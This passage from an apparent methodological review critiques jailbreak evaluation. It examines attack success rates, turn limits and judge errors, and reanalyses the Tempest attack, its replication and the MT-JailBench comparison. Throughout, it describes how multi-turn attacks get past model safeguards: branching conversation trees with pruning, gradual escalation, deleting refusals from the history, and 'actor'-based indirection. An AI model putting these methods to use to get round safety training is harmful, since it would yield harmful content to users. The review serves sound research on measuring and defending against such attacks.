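Requests like these can distort a ranking of models, because a model that answers legitimate questions looks less safe than one that refuses them. The 83% resampling result comes from the same 160 requests, so some of the successes it counts were probably answers to legitimate questions.

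Comparisons between categories are also hard to interpret because nobody has matched the difficulty of the requests. A higher rate for adult content than for hate speech may only mean that the adult-content requests were milder. Chouldechova and colleagues accept such comparisons if each set of requests represents what users ask a deployed system, because the two rates then measure how often the system fails in practice.

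### Turn limits, restarts and the choice of reply

Although the worked examples all involve single messages, the medical analogy fits conversations even more closely. A model "survives" until the turn at which it gives a harmful answer, so comparing a five-turn test with a ten-turn test is like comparing two-year with three-year survival. Let T be the turn limit. A study can estimate either of two probabilities:

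α_any(T) = P(at least one of the first T replies succeeds)

α_last(T) = P(reply T succeeds)

The first can only rise as T grows, while the second can fall.

*SoK* (2026), a systematic survey of multi-turn attacks, counts a request as a success if any reply within the turn limit passes the judge. *SEMA-Auto* judges only the last reply, which misses some earlier successes. It reports that among conversations with a success at some turn, the last reply failed in 10.9 to 30.8% of cases for an attack called SEMA and 3.9 to 8.4% for one called TRACE, depending on the test set and the judge.

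Losses that uneven could change which attack ranks higher. Suppose one attack gets a harmful answer at some point in 60% of conversations and loses 30.8% of those successes by the last turn, while another gets a harmful answer in 50% of conversations and loses 8.4%. Judged only on the last reply, the first attack scores 41.5% and the second 45.8%.

A real attacker would keep a harmful answer whatever the model said later, so α_any better reflects the danger. But the judge's mistakes also accumulate over the turns, so two studies with the same judge can have different false positive rates if their turn limits differ. If the judge mistook 5% of failed replies for successes, and its errors were independent, it would wrongly count 23% of failed five-turn conversations and 40% of failed ten-turn ones as successes. Some of the successes that *SEMA-Auto* counts as lost may have been judge errors.

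If researchers published the share of conversations in which the attack had succeeded by each turn, readers could compare a ten-turn study with a five-turn study at turn 5. The comparison would still be approximate, since an attacker with ten turns may escalate more slowly than one with five.

Backtracking is part of the threat model as well as the budget, because it assumes the attacker can delete a refusal from the conversation history. This is easy for an attacker who sends the whole conversation to the model through an API, but it may be impossible in a product that stores the history itself.

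Each restart begins a new conversation, so a study that allows three conversations per request measures ASR@3 with each conversation as one attempt. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k can describe separate conversations, at least for one request and a fixed p, but not the turns within a conversation, because each message depends on the last reply. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) likewise counts a hundred messages from an expert, each adapted to the last answer, as one trial. A second trial has to start with nothing carried over, so conversations run by a program that learns from its earlier ones don't count as separate trials.

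Two attacks that use the same total number of queries can still require different amounts of computation. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the query count doesn't include the computation added by helper models and longer replies.

A test request can mean something different in a conversation than in a single-turn test. On three of the ten political requests, Llama 3 asked for more details instead of producing anything. Chouldechova and colleagues classed two of these as clearly acceptable, but only for a single-turn test, because the next reply might break the policy if the user supplied the details.

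### Recommendations and replies

Chouldechova and colleagues make four recommendations for studies that want to compare rates:

1. Define what the study measures, for example with a threat model.
2. Choose estimands that can be compared and that would support the intended claim.
3. Check that complying with each test request really would meet the success criteria.
4. Report the judge's performance separately for each target and attack, and correct the rates statistically where its errors differ.

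They add that a comparison often can't be repaired afterwards unless the original team logged its data in great detail. Promptfoo, which makes testing software, similarly reports in its blog post *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* that its staff regularly can't reproduce a published rate without reconstructing details that the paper left out.

None of this applies to red teaming that only looks for failures. One harmful answer proves that a system can produce it, and Chouldechova and colleagues say that such work does not need an attack success rate.

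Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues had earlier taken a stricter position in *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory* (2024), arguing that attack success rates "generally should not be compared across time, settings, or systems". Their later conditions for comparison are more useful because a careful study can meet them.

*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that even a valid success rate describes only one version of an attack. In its tests of two attack families, the best version failed on some requests where other versions succeeded. A developer who fixed only the weaknesses behind the published rate would leave the model open to those other versions, so the paper recommends that studies report results across many versions.

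Kaur accepts the criticism of comparisons but disagrees with people who conclude from it that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. If a model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts, the chance of seeing none in 299 independent prompts is 0.99^299, or just under 5%. Finding no harmful answers in a few hundred prompts is therefore good evidence that the rate is below 1%. Equally strong evidence that the rate is below 0.1% requires about 3,000 prompts.

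Comparing two models is much harder. According to Kaur, a tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between harm rates of 0.5% and 1%. With a set the size of AdvBench, which has 520 prompts, the tester would detect that difference less than a quarter of the time.

Kaur also argues that a high success rate doesn't make an attack a good test. Suppose an attack succeeds on 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A failure is then nine times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one. If the attack instead succeeds on 85% of safe models, a failure is only one and a half times as likely with a safe model, so it is weak evidence that the model is safe. To get real figures, a tester would have to run the attack on a model known to be unsafe and on one known to be acceptable, and Kaur says developers almost never publish even the result for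 the unsafe model.

Kaur's calculations use the harm rate as the judge records it, so the judge's mistakes carry over into the results. The worst judge in Gao's comparison found only 6% of harmful answers. With a judge like that, and ignoring false alarms, a model that gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts would have about an 84% chance of a clean result on 299 prompts, compared with 5% if the judge made no mistakes.

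## Tempest and its replication on ten newer models

Tempest is an automated multi-turn attack that explores many conversations with the target model at once. In 2025, Zhou and Arel reported that it succeeded on 92 to 100% of requests, depending on the model. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (Young, December 2025) ran a modified version of their program on ten newer models and concluded that the attack still worked. The two studies use the same requests and turn limit, so they look easier to compare than most of the Crescendo results, but Young changed the attacker model and the judge, and tested none of the original targets.

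Zhou and Arel, both at a company called Intology, first described the attack in *Siege* in March 2025. They then presented it at a conference workshop as TEMPEST, and ACL, a leading conference on language processing, accepted the paper for its main proceedings. The acknowledgements credit Zochi, an AI system, with the hypothesis, ideas, experiments and writing. People checked the results and code, drew the diagram and made the final edits. Intology's announcement, *zochi publishes a paper*, calls Zochi the first AI system to independently pass peer review at a top-tier conference.

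### How much one search can try

A Crescendo run follows one conversation and backtracks when the target refuses. Tempest treats the conversation as a tree in which every exchange can continue in several ways. At each turn the program does the following:

1. For each conversation it has kept, the attacker model writes several alternative next messages.
2. The target answers each message in its own copy of the conversation.
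3. The judge scores each reply from 0 (safe or refused) to 10 (fully harmful).
4. If a reply scores 10, the program records a success. Otherwise it keeps the conversations with the highest total scores and discards the rest.

Pruning means discarding the weaker conversations. Scores from 1 to 9 indicate partial answers, and the attacker model can reuse what it learned from those answers in any of the other conversations.

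The search stops after five turns, but that limits only the length of each conversation. Suppose the program writes B new messages for each conversation and keeps at most K conversations after each turn. The first turn then takes B queries to the target and each later turn takes up to K × B, so a search of T turns can use at most

B + (T − 1) × K × B

queries. With three new messages, five conversations and five turns, that makes 3 + 4 × 15 = 63. A "five-turn attack" of this kind can therefore send the target more than ten times as many messages as a single five-turn conversation.

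### Results on the original three models

Zhou and Arel used Mixtral, an open model from Mistral AI, as the attacker and a judge based on GPT-4. On the 100 JailbreakBench behaviours, Tempest succeeded on 100% against GPT-3.5-Turbo, 97% against GPT-4 and 92% against Llama-3.1-70B. Successful attacks averaged 44.0, 48.2 and 51.8 queries respectively. Five conversations of five turns would need only 25 queries without branching, so Tempest must also have tried alternative messages within the conversations.

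The paper counts each Tempest search as one attempt and compares it with a single conversation from the other attacks. On GPT-4, this gives success rates of 97% for Tempest and 31.7% for Crescendo. But one Tempest search uses about as many queries as eight Crescendo conversations of six queries each.

A fairer comparison is with GOAT, the attack by Pavlova and colleagues, when it is given ten attempts, which use 60 queries in total. Its success rate on GPT-4 is then 87.9%, nine percentage points below Tempest's. On Llama-3.1-70B its success rate is 91.0%, and it succeeds on one fewer behaviour than Tempest.

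The abstract adds that Tempest uses fewer queries than these baselines. That depends on making GOAT carry out all ten attempts even after it has succeeded, while counting for Tempest only the queries a success required. GOAT succeeded on 46.6% of the GPT-4 behaviours with its first attempt. An attacker who stopped at the first success would spend six queries on each of those and at most 60 on each of the others, so the average would be no more than

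0.466 × 6 + 0.534 × 60 = 34.8

queries, compared with 48.2 for Tempest. The same calculation for Llama-3.1-70B gives at most 30.3, compared with 51.8. Tempest has the higher success rate on GPT-4, but the published figures don't show that it is cheaper.

Zhou and Arel tested Tempest on GPT-4 with different numbers of parallel conversations. The success rate was 97% with five conversations and fell to 41% with one, close to GOAT's 46.6% for one conversation. They conclude that exploring several paths at the same time is crucial.

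More tries alone could explain much of that rise. If each conversation had an independent 41% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed on 93% of behaviours, or on somewhat fewer if some behaviours are harder to elicit than others. Sharing information between conversations may therefore add something. Running five conversations that share nothing, with the same total number of queries, would show how much.

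Several details of the original paper are unclear, which makes it harder to replicate. The paper defines success in two ways. Under the first definition, an attack succeeds if any reply scores 10 or if the scores in a conversation add up to more than a threshold, whose value the paper doesn't give. Five replies that each scored 4 could therefore count as a success, even though none of them was fully harmful. Under the second, an attack succeeds only if a reply scores 10. The published pseudocode follows the second definition, so Zhou and Arel probably used it for the results.

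The same 97% also appears as the rate on GPT-4 in one table and on GPT-4 Turbo, a different model, in another. The attacker's name, "Mixtral-7x22B", is apparently a misprint for Mixtral-8x22B. The human check and peer review both missed these slips. They leave a replicator unsure which target and attacker models were used, though they don't show that the success rates are wrong.

### The replication

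Young re-ran Tempest with several parts replaced, adapting the published code to reach models through Ollama, a service for running language models.

| | Zhou and Arel | Young |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker model | Mixtral | DeepSeek V3.1 |
| Judge | Based on GPT-4 | DeepSeek V3.1, with Llama Guard 3 as a check |
| Score needed for success | 10 out of 10 | 10 out of 10 |
| Parallel conversations | Five | Six or twelve, depending on the passage |
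| Turn limit | Five | Five |
| Requests | 100, JailbreakBench | The same 100 |
| Targets | GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4, Llama-3.1-70B | Ten others, from eight companies |

Young describes the query budget inconsistently. The procedure allows each behaviour six conversations of up to five turns, or at most 30 queries to the target, but the two GPT-OSS models each received about 80 per behaviour. Elsewhere Young gives a branching factor of six and up to twelve active conversations. If the program wrote six new messages for each of twelve conversations, the formula above allows up to 294 queries, so the observed counts fit this second description much better.

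The 1,000 harmful behaviours mentioned in the abstract are the same 100 behaviours tested once on each of ten models. The attack succeeded in 839 of these 1,000 tests, or 83.9%. The tests took 97,501 queries, of which 31,208 went to the target models and the rest to the attacker model and the judge.

| Target | Success rate | Queries to the target per behaviour | Stored turns per behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
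| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99% | 7.2 | 1.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | 99% | 24.1 | 2.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 97% | 12.7 | 1.6 |
| Cogito 2.1 | 96% | 33.2 | 3.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 78% | 80.4 | 9.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 73% | 79.7 | 11.4 |
| MiniMax M2 | 55% | 42.6 | 22.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42% | 28.0 | 17.2 |

The last two columns come from dividing the published totals by 100. Young tested three hypotheses:

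- Tempest would remain effective against newer models.
- A model's size would not predict how well it resists.
- Extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in text before it answers, would improve resistance.

Young concludes that the results support all three.

### Whether the attack remained effective

Young's rule for the first hypothesis is that a success rate within five points of the original results means the attack's effectiveness has persisted, while a rate more than ten points lower would suggest a meaningful improvement in safety. Six models are within five points of the original 97% on GPT-4, and the other four are 19 to 55 points below it, so the result is more mixed than "supported" suggests. The overall rate of 83.9%, which Young also cites as evidence of persistence, is 13 points below the GPT-4 result.

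The average depends heavily on the choice of models. Replacing Gemma 3 and Mistral Large 3 with two models as resistant as Kimi K2 Thinking would lower it to 72.3%, even with the same attack and no change to the other models.

OpenAI is the only company with models in both studies. Its older models had rates of 100% and 97%, and its GPT-OSS models had rates of 78% and 73%, even though the program sent them more messages per behaviour than the original attack needed on average. The lower rates may reflect an improvement in the models, or DeepSeek V3.1 may be a weaker attacker than Mixtral against these targets or a stricter judge than GPT-4. The GPT-OSS models are also a separate line whose weights OpenAI publishes, not simply later versions of GPT-4.

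The high rates on the other six models are also hard to interpret, because a stronger attacker or a more lenient judge could have kept the rate near 97% even if the newer models resisted better. Nobody can tell whether the models changed, the method changed or the two changes partly cancelled out without a result for an old target under the new settings.

Young's account of the original differs from the Tempest paper, which makes the comparison even less certain. Young describes the original attacker as GPT-4 and gives the Llama-3.1-70B rate as 97%, but the Tempest paper names Mixtral as the attacker and reports 92% in its results table. The error in the rate may come from the Tempest paper's conclusion, which gives the success rates as "97-100%" and omits the paper's own Llama result. Young may also have used another version of the paper.

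The replication's reference list has similar mistakes. It credits *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* and *Automating Deception* to people who did not write them. Readers should check its statements about other studies against the originals. The baseline for the first hypothesis depends on these citations, though the new measurements don't.

The choice of targets also limits what the results show about frontier models, the most capable models of their time. One target has 12 billion parameters, and none is a closed flagship model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The replication therefore supports conclusions about the ten models it tested, but not its general claim that current frontier models remain vulnerable.

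### Successes after one message

For some targets, the test was hardly multi-turn. All 100 successful conversations with Mistral Large 3 lasted one turn. The program sent the model only 115 messages in total, so the first message succeeded on at least 85 behaviours. Gemma 3 gave the harmful answer in the first reply of a conversation on at least 89 behaviours, although the program sometimes had to try several opening messages.

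Like the first-message successes in the Crescendo and *ADVERSA* results, these say almost nothing about what a longer conversation adds.

Young also didn't run the unmodified requests as a baseline, so the 100% for Mistral Large 3 may partly reflect requests the model would have complied with anyway. Sending each request once would have taken only 100 queries per model.

For Kimi K2 and GLM-4.6, the number of turns leaves out most of the attacker's work. The stored Kimi K2 conversations average 1.6 turns per behaviour, but the program sent 12.7 messages per behaviour to that model and 24.1 to GLM-4.6. A short successful conversation can be the only success among many attempts, so its length is a poor measure of how easily a model can be attacked.

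### Averages longer than the limit

For the resistant models, Young reports averages of up to 22.7 turns and defines the measure as the mean number of turns a successful attack required. Conversations were limited to five turns, so this average cannot exceed five.

For nine of the ten models, the paper's averages match the stored turns divided by 100 behaviours, so they seem to include the behaviours on which the attack failed. The exception is GLM-4.6, where the division gives 2.4 and the paper reports 2.0.

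MiniMax M2's 55 successful conversations could contain at most 275 turns, but the files hold 2,266. The remaining turns, at least 1,991, most likely come from the 45 failed searches. That would average about 44 turns per failed search, which is more than six five-turn conversations can contain (30) but fewer than twelve can (60).

According to the caption, the stored counts cover only successful paths, but that can't be right for this model. The same limit rules it out for both GPT-OSS models and Kimi K2 Thinking.

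So 22.7 mostly reflects how often the attack failed and the several conversations the program stored for each failure. It doesn't show that MiniMax M2 resisted for more than twenty turns before complying. No single conversation could last ten turns, although Young describes the resistant models as having "persistent" defences that eventually yield after ten or more. The figures don't show how many turns the successful attacks on these models took.

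The number of queries is a better guide to the attacker's effort, although it doesn't track resistance as closely as Young suggests. Kimi K2 Thinking, the most resistant model, received 28 messages per behaviour, fewer than the 33 sent to Cogito 2.1, which had a 96% attack success rate. The count rises when messages rarely succeed, but also when the program searches longer before giving up.

### One model as attacker, judge and target

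DeepSeek V3.1 wrote the attacks, judged the replies and was one of the ten targets, so it judged its own answers to its own messages. Attacks on it had a 99% success rate, in line with the other vulnerable models, but with rates this close to the maximum, a bias towards counting replies as successes would not show.

Young acknowledges the overlap and used Llama Guard 3 as a second judge on a random sample of 500 conversations. The two judges agreed on 394 of them, or 78.8%. Because two judges can agree by luck, Young also reports Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

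kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it was 0.537, which Young calls moderate.

DeepSeek counted 74 conversations as harmful that Llama Guard rated safe, while Llama Guard flagged 32 that DeepSeek did not. Young calls this a conservative bias that strengthens the findings. It would be conservative for a developer deciding whether to release a model, who would rather see a false alarm than miss a danger, but in a study of how often an attack succeeds, extra positives inflate the result. Young concedes that the success rates may be slightly too high.

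The size of the overestimate is hard to judge from this sample. The published agreement and kappa imply that DeepSeek marked either about 69% or about 39% of the 500 conversations as harmful. Both are well below the overall success rate of 83.9%, so the sample can't be a random selection of the 1,000 final outcomes. It may include conversations from failed searches.

If the rate was 69%, Llama Guard rejected about a fifth of DeepSeek's positive verdicts. If the rate was 39%, it rejected nearly two fifths. The share of disputed verdicts among the final successes could differ from either figure, but rejecting a fifth of the 839 successes would leave an overall success rate of roughly 66%.

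Llama Guard isn't a reliable standard either. It sorts text into categories of unsafe content and doesn't check whether a reply fulfils the original request. In the test by Ha and colleagues, it classified about two thirds of a set of successful human attacks as safe. Some of the 74 disputed conversations may therefore be successful attacks that it missed. Human labels would settle which ones, and Young recommends them for future replications.

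It is also unclear whether the main judge counted harmful answers with caveats as full successes. Young gives harmful answers with significant caveats a score of 8 or 9, which is only a partial success. Later in the paper, however, Young reports that models often produced harmful content with extensive disclaimers and defends counting those answers as full successes. The judge could therefore have counted the same kind of answer as a full success for one behaviour but not for another.

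False positives accumulate over a long search, so they matter most for the GPT-OSS models, which each received about 80 messages per behaviour. Even a low error rate could make these models look noticeably weaker than they are, but it would barely affect Mistral Large 3, which received about one message per behaviour.

Other researchers would need the replies to score them again. The paper says the released result files contain full conversation histories, but it also says Young won't publish full logs with harmful output. Redacted logs would help clarify the turn counts, but a new judge can't score harmful passages that have been replaced with category labels.

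### Model size and company

The second hypothesis, that model size doesn't matter, rests mainly on a correlation. Across the ten models, Young reports a rank correlation of −0.12 (p = 0.74) between attack success rate and number of parameters, the adjustable values that make up a model. Young treats the lack of a significant relationship as support for the hypothesis.

Ten models are too few to support that. A rank correlation would have to be about 0.65 or more in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, so the test would miss most moderate relationships. Its result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from roughly −0.7 to +0.6.

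Leaving out a single model can also change the sign of the correlation. One of the paper's charts omits Kimi K2 Thinking but gives the same −0.12 for the remaining nine models. Recalculating from the published sizes and success rates gives about −0.08 with all ten models and +0.22 with those nine. Neither value is evidence of a relationship between size and success rate.

The two GPT-OSS models are a better comparison, because they come from one company and differ greatly in size. The attack succeeded on 78% of behaviours with the 21-billion-parameter model and 73% with the 117-billion-parameter model. The standard error of the difference is about six points, so the five-point gap could easily be due to chance. A very large model can still be easy to attack, since the attack had a 97% success rate against Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters.

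Young also concludes that the quality of safety training varies substantially between companies, but six of the eight companies have only one model in the test. Moonshot AI's two models have rates of 97% and 42%, a gap almost as wide as that between the highest and lowest rates in the study. Individual models clearly differ, but ranking companies would require testing several models from each.

### Kimi K2 and Kimi K2 Thinking

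In the replication, the attack succeeded on 97% of behaviours with Moonshot's Kimi K2 and 42% with its Kimi K2 Thinking. Both models faced the same attacker, judge and behaviours. The 55-point difference is more than ten standard errors, which is too large to be due to chance.

Young treats this as a controlled comparison in which the only difference is whether the model reasons before answering. Young states that the two models have the same architecture, number of parameters and training data, but cites no document from Moonshot for this. Models with the same architecture and size can still differ in training. Developers usually teach a model to reason at length through additional training, which can include new examples of when to refuse. If Kimi K2 Thinking had such training, it could account for some or all of the drop.

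Young notes that earlier findings on reasoning and safety conflict. One study the paper cites found that reasoning models were safer with their reasoning switched off. An attack aimed at the visible reasoning cut refusal rates from 98% to below 2%. Another study found a lower attack success rate for DeepSeek-R1 (34.94%) than for its counterpart without reasoning (39.14%).

Young suggests that reasoning gives a model a chance to recognise ordinary manipulation but also gives an attacker something new to exploit. That could reconcile the findings, but the 55-point drop is many times larger than the four-point difference for DeepSeek-R1, which is a reason to suspect that something besides reasoning contributed.

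The replication lists Cogito 2.1 as a reasoning model, and the attack succeeded against it on 96% of behaviours. The paper doesn't make clear whether Cogito was reasoning during the test, but if it was, reasoning alone gave it little protection.

The way the search ended may also have lowered the attack's success rate against Kimi K2 Thinking. The attack failed on 58 behaviours, yet the program sent the model only 2,804 messages in total. Even if each of the 42 successes took a single message, the failures averaged at most 48 messages each, far below the ceiling of 294.

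Pruning is a likely reason. A model that refuses outright gives the program no partial answers to build on, so the program may discard every conversation and stop early. An attacker who started again might have raised the 42%. A larger budget or a better search could only find more successes, although Young calls the study's results an upper bound on vulnerability because the attacker model was large.

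A limit on the length of the target's replies may also have affected the results. The paper doesn't state one, but if there was one, long reasoning could have used it up and left an incomplete answer, which would count as a failed attack. The average score or length of the failed replies would help show whether this happened.

A cleaner test would compare the same weights with reasoning switched on and off. Young tested DeepSeek V3.1 only in its standard mode, and acknowledges that the Kimi pair alone can't show whether the benefit extends to other models. The result shows that Kimi K2 Thinking was much harder for this program to attack than Kimi K2, but it doesn't establish why.

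### The run that would separate the causes

Two findings hold up despite these problems. The modified program got six newer models to give answers that its judge rated fully harmful on almost every behaviour. Even if a fifth of those verdicts were wrong, the true rates would still be close to 80%. Some of the ten models were also much harder to attack than others under the same conditions. The rate was 100% for Mistral Large 3 and 55% for MiniMax M2, and the judge would have to make very different mistakes on the two models to produce that gap if they were equally hard to attack.

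The differences may not all come from the models, though. Young accessed the models through a cloud service and points out that its filters could have affected the results. OpenAI and Google publish the weights of GPT-OSS and Gemma 3, so a tester could repeat at least those runs on a private machine without outside filters.

The most useful addition would have been one of the original targets. Llama-3.1-70B is the obvious choice, because Meta publishes its weights and the model hasn't changed, whereas OpenAI can alter or retire GPT-4. Young could have run the modified program on it with DeepSeek V3.1 as attacker and judge, and compared the result with the original 92%:

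- A rate near 92% would suggest that the changes in method made little difference overall. The lower rates on GPT-OSS, MiniMax M2 and Kimi K2 Thinking would then probably reflect the models or the systems around them.
- A rate near 75% would mean that the modified program was weaker or its judge stricter. The GPT-OSS models might then be no harder to attack than Llama-3.1-70B.
- A rate near 100% would suggest a stronger attacker or a more lenient judge, and some of the apparent persistence on the newer models could come from that.

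One run would not separate the effect of changing the attacker from the effect of changing the judge, since a stronger attacker and a stricter judge could offset each other. A second run with the original attacker and the new judge would help separate them. The whole replication cost about $2,400, or $240 per model on average, so the two runs together might have added about a fifth to the cost.

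## Five attacks under the same budget and the same judges

The Tempest replication changed the targets, the attacker model and the judge together, so it is hard to compare with the original. In *MT-JailBench*, published in May 2026, Zhang and colleagues tried to change one thing at a time. They rewrote five published multi-turn attacks to run in one framework and tested them on the same 159 HarmBench behaviours. The attacker model was always Qwen-2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba.

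One of the five is Crescendo, which escalates gradually from a harmless opening. The other four work as follows:

- CoA, from *Chain of Attack* (2024), plans its messages in advance and measures how close each reply comes in meaning to the harmful request, to decide whether to go on, retry or step back.
- FITD, from *Foot-In-The-Door* by Weng, Jin and colleagues (2025), plans a series of requests that rise in steps to the harmful one, and adds a step in between when the target refuses.
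- ActorBreaker, from *LLMs know their vulnerabilities* by Ren, Li and colleagues (2024), looks for people and things ("actors") connected with the harmful subject and plans a separate conversation around each.
- XTeaming, from *X-Teaming* by Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025), uses language models in separate roles to plan several different conversations, write the messages, score the replies and revise messages that do badly.

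Zhang and colleagues divide every attack into five parts:

- the attack strategy, which is the general plan for the conversation
- prompt generation, which turns the plan into messages
- prompt refinement, which rewrites a message that failed
- the evaluation function, which judges the replies
- flow control, which decides whether to continue, retry, restart or stop

Most published comparisons set one complete program against another. If one scores higher, the reason could be any of the five parts or a bigger budget. With interchangeable parts, a researcher can replace one, keep the other four and see how much the success rate changes. Separating the parts also reveals differences that a success rate doesn't show. For instance, CoA and FITD use yes-or-no judges, while the other three attacks use a five-point scale in this framework.

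### Fifty interactions or ten

The first experiment compares two budgets, measured in interactions. An interaction is one message to the target and its reply, so each retry counts as one. The larger budget allows up to 50 interactions and roughly follows each attack's original settings. Under it, ActorBreaker can restart with up to five actors, and XTeaming with up to ten strategies. The smaller budget allows up to ten interactions, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts. Conversations are limited to five turns under both budgets.

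The table gives the results on GPT-4o. "Own judge" means the judge that guided the attack, and "three judges" means that all three judges described below had to agree.

| Attack | 50 interactions, own judge | 10 interactions, own judge | 50 interactions, three judges | 10 interactions, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoA | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| XTeaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |
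| FITD | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |

ActorBreaker's success rate fell the most, from 64.8% to 30.8%. Fewer tries could explain the whole drop. If every behaviour had the same 30.8% chance of success with each actor, five independent tries would succeed on 84% of behaviours (1 − 0.692^5), which is more than the measured 64.8%.

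Ren and colleagues had already seen a similar effect. Their attack succeeded on 44% of requests to GPT-4o when it used actors from one of their six categories, and on 80% when it used actors from all six. They take this as evidence that variety helps, but each extra category also added three actors, and so three more tries.

Crescendo's rate rose from 74.2% to 79.3%, although it had fewer chances. These rates correspond to 118 and 126 of the 159 behaviours. The standard error of the difference is

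sqrt(0.742 × 0.258/159 + 0.793 × 0.207/159) = 0.047

so the rise of five points is only about one standard error and could easily be chance. The real error is probably smaller because both runs used the same behaviours. Even so, a net gain of eight behaviours would reach two standard errors only if no more than 16 behaviours changed outcome between the runs, and Zhang and colleagues don't publish that count. On the other three targets (GPT-5 and two Llama 3 models), Crescendo's rate changed by between +0.8 and −3.2 points, so the smaller budget seems to have made little difference to it.

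### Three judges instead of one

In the second experiment, Zhang and colleagues changed only how they judged the results from the larger budget. An attack now had to satisfy three judges to count as a success: the yes-or-no judges from CoA and FITD, and a five-point judge adapted from ActorBreaker and XTeaming, which both count only the top score as a success.

FITD's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 86.8% to 17.6%, while Crescendo's fell only from 74.2% to 64.8%. FITD kept 20% of its success rate, CoA 53%, ActorBreaker 67%, XTeaming 83% and Crescendo 87%.

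FITD's judge does seem lenient. Weng and colleagues reported average success rates of 94% on one test set and 91% on the other. In their own experiments, they also had GPT-4o score the replies from 1 to 5, and the average at the last step was 4.23. At most 81% of the replies could have scored 5, which would require all the others to have scored 1, so the true share may be much smaller.

But the design of the experiment also puts FITD and CoA at a disadvantage. Each program stops when its own judge reports a success. FITD therefore stopped at the first answer that passed its lenient judge, even if it had interactions left to try for a fuller one. Crescendo, ActorBreaker and XTeaming continued until the five-point judge reported a success, and Zhang and colleagues found that this judge generally gave the lowest success rates. Crescendo's original program didn't use that judge. FITD might score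 well above 17.6% if the five-point judge guided it from the start, but the paper doesn't report such a run.

The stopping rule may also explain why CoA's judge found fewer than half as many successes as FITD's judge on FITD's conversations, even though the two judges generally give similar rates. Zhang and colleagues suggest that judges written for a particular attack may overfit to it. A simpler explanation is that FITD keeps going until its own judge marks an answer as a success, so its recorded successes include that judge's false positives, and another judge wouldn't necessarily make the same errors.

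### Whether requiring agreement undercounts

Requiring three judges to agree reduces false positives but can also exclude real successes. Suppose each judge recognises 90% of real successes and wrongly passes 10% of failures, and their errors are independent. All three would recognise 0.9^3, or 73%, of the real successes and pass 0.1% of the failures. The judges in *MT-JailBench* are three sets of instructions for the same model, GPT-4o, so their errors probably overlap. They would then miss fewer real successes than three independent judges, but pass more failures.

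The best evidence of an undercount comes from ActorBreaker. Ren and colleagues had ten people label each answer in a sample and took the majority verdict. On GPT-4o, people counted 88% as successes and the five-point judge counted 82%. The figures were 80% and 74% on Llama-3-8B, and 70% and 74% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The five-point judge alone was therefore close to the human total. In *MT-JailBench*, the two extra judges rejected a third of the ActorBreaker successes that the five-point judge had accepted. If the five-point judge was about as accurate in *MT-JailBench*, many of the rejected answers were real successes.

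This evidence is limited because two totals can match even when the judge and the people disagree about individual answers. The earlier audits also found that language-model judges often count too many successes. Zhang and colleagues had no human labels, so the three-judge rates are best read as results under a strict rule, and the true rates may be somewhat higher.

### The ranking on GPT-4o

Under the original settings, CoA ranked first on GPT-4o, followed by XTeaming, FITD, Crescendo and ActorBreaker. With ten interactions and three judges, the order was Crescendo, XTeaming, CoA, ActorBreaker and FITD. The change in judges explains why FITD fell from third to last, since the budget barely affected it.

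Parts of the new ranking are uncertain. Crescendo leads XTeaming by 7.5 points, or 1.4 standard errors. The paper calls Crescendo the strongest attack on three of the four targets, but its lead is less than two standard errors on each of them. XTeaming's lead on GPT-5 is no more certain. These two attacks are much more clearly ahead of the other three on GPT-4o, where even XTeaming leads CoA by 15 points.

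The order of the top two also depends on the choice of ten interactions. In a later experiment, Zhang and colleagues ran both attacks with up to 20 interactions, again without restarts. With the five-point judge alone, the rates on GPT-4o were:

| Maximum interactions | Crescendo | XTeaming |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 79.3% | 71.7% |
| 20 | 78.6% | 81.8% |
| 50, with restarts | 74.2% | 87.9% |

XTeaming leads by more than three standard errors at 50 interactions. It is designed to try many plans, and a budget of ten interactions allows only one. The smaller budget is a fair test of what an attacker can achieve with ten messages, but it can't show which method is better in general.

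He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, found a similar reversal among attacks that send each message without any conversation history. On Llama-3.1-8B, an attack that searches with the help of an attacker model had a success rate of 60.5% after five messages, compared with 43.5% for one that tries random variations. After 100 messages, the random attack was ahead by 96.0% to 91.5%, although that gap is slightly under two standard errors. He and colleagues recommend publishing the success rate at every budget up to the maximum, so that readers can see where the order changes. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend reporting cumulative failures over repeated interactions.

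The five-turn limit affects some attacks more than others. Weng and colleagues used 12 steps for FITD and found that its success rate peaked between 9 and 12. Crescendo originally used 10 turns and XTeaming 7, while ActorBreaker already used 5. Even the larger budget is therefore smaller than the original setting for three of the attacks.

Some messages to the target may also not count towards the limit of ten interactions. CoA's rule for continuing requires a reply generated without the conversation history, and FITD's planning stage can test its opening message on the target. Zhang and colleagues removed FITD's test from a later experiment because it bypassed the framework's normal loop. They don't say whether either kind of message counted towards the limit in the main comparison. If neither did, CoA and FITD had slightly more access to the target than the other attacks, which makes their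 low three-judge rates harder to attribute to the budget.

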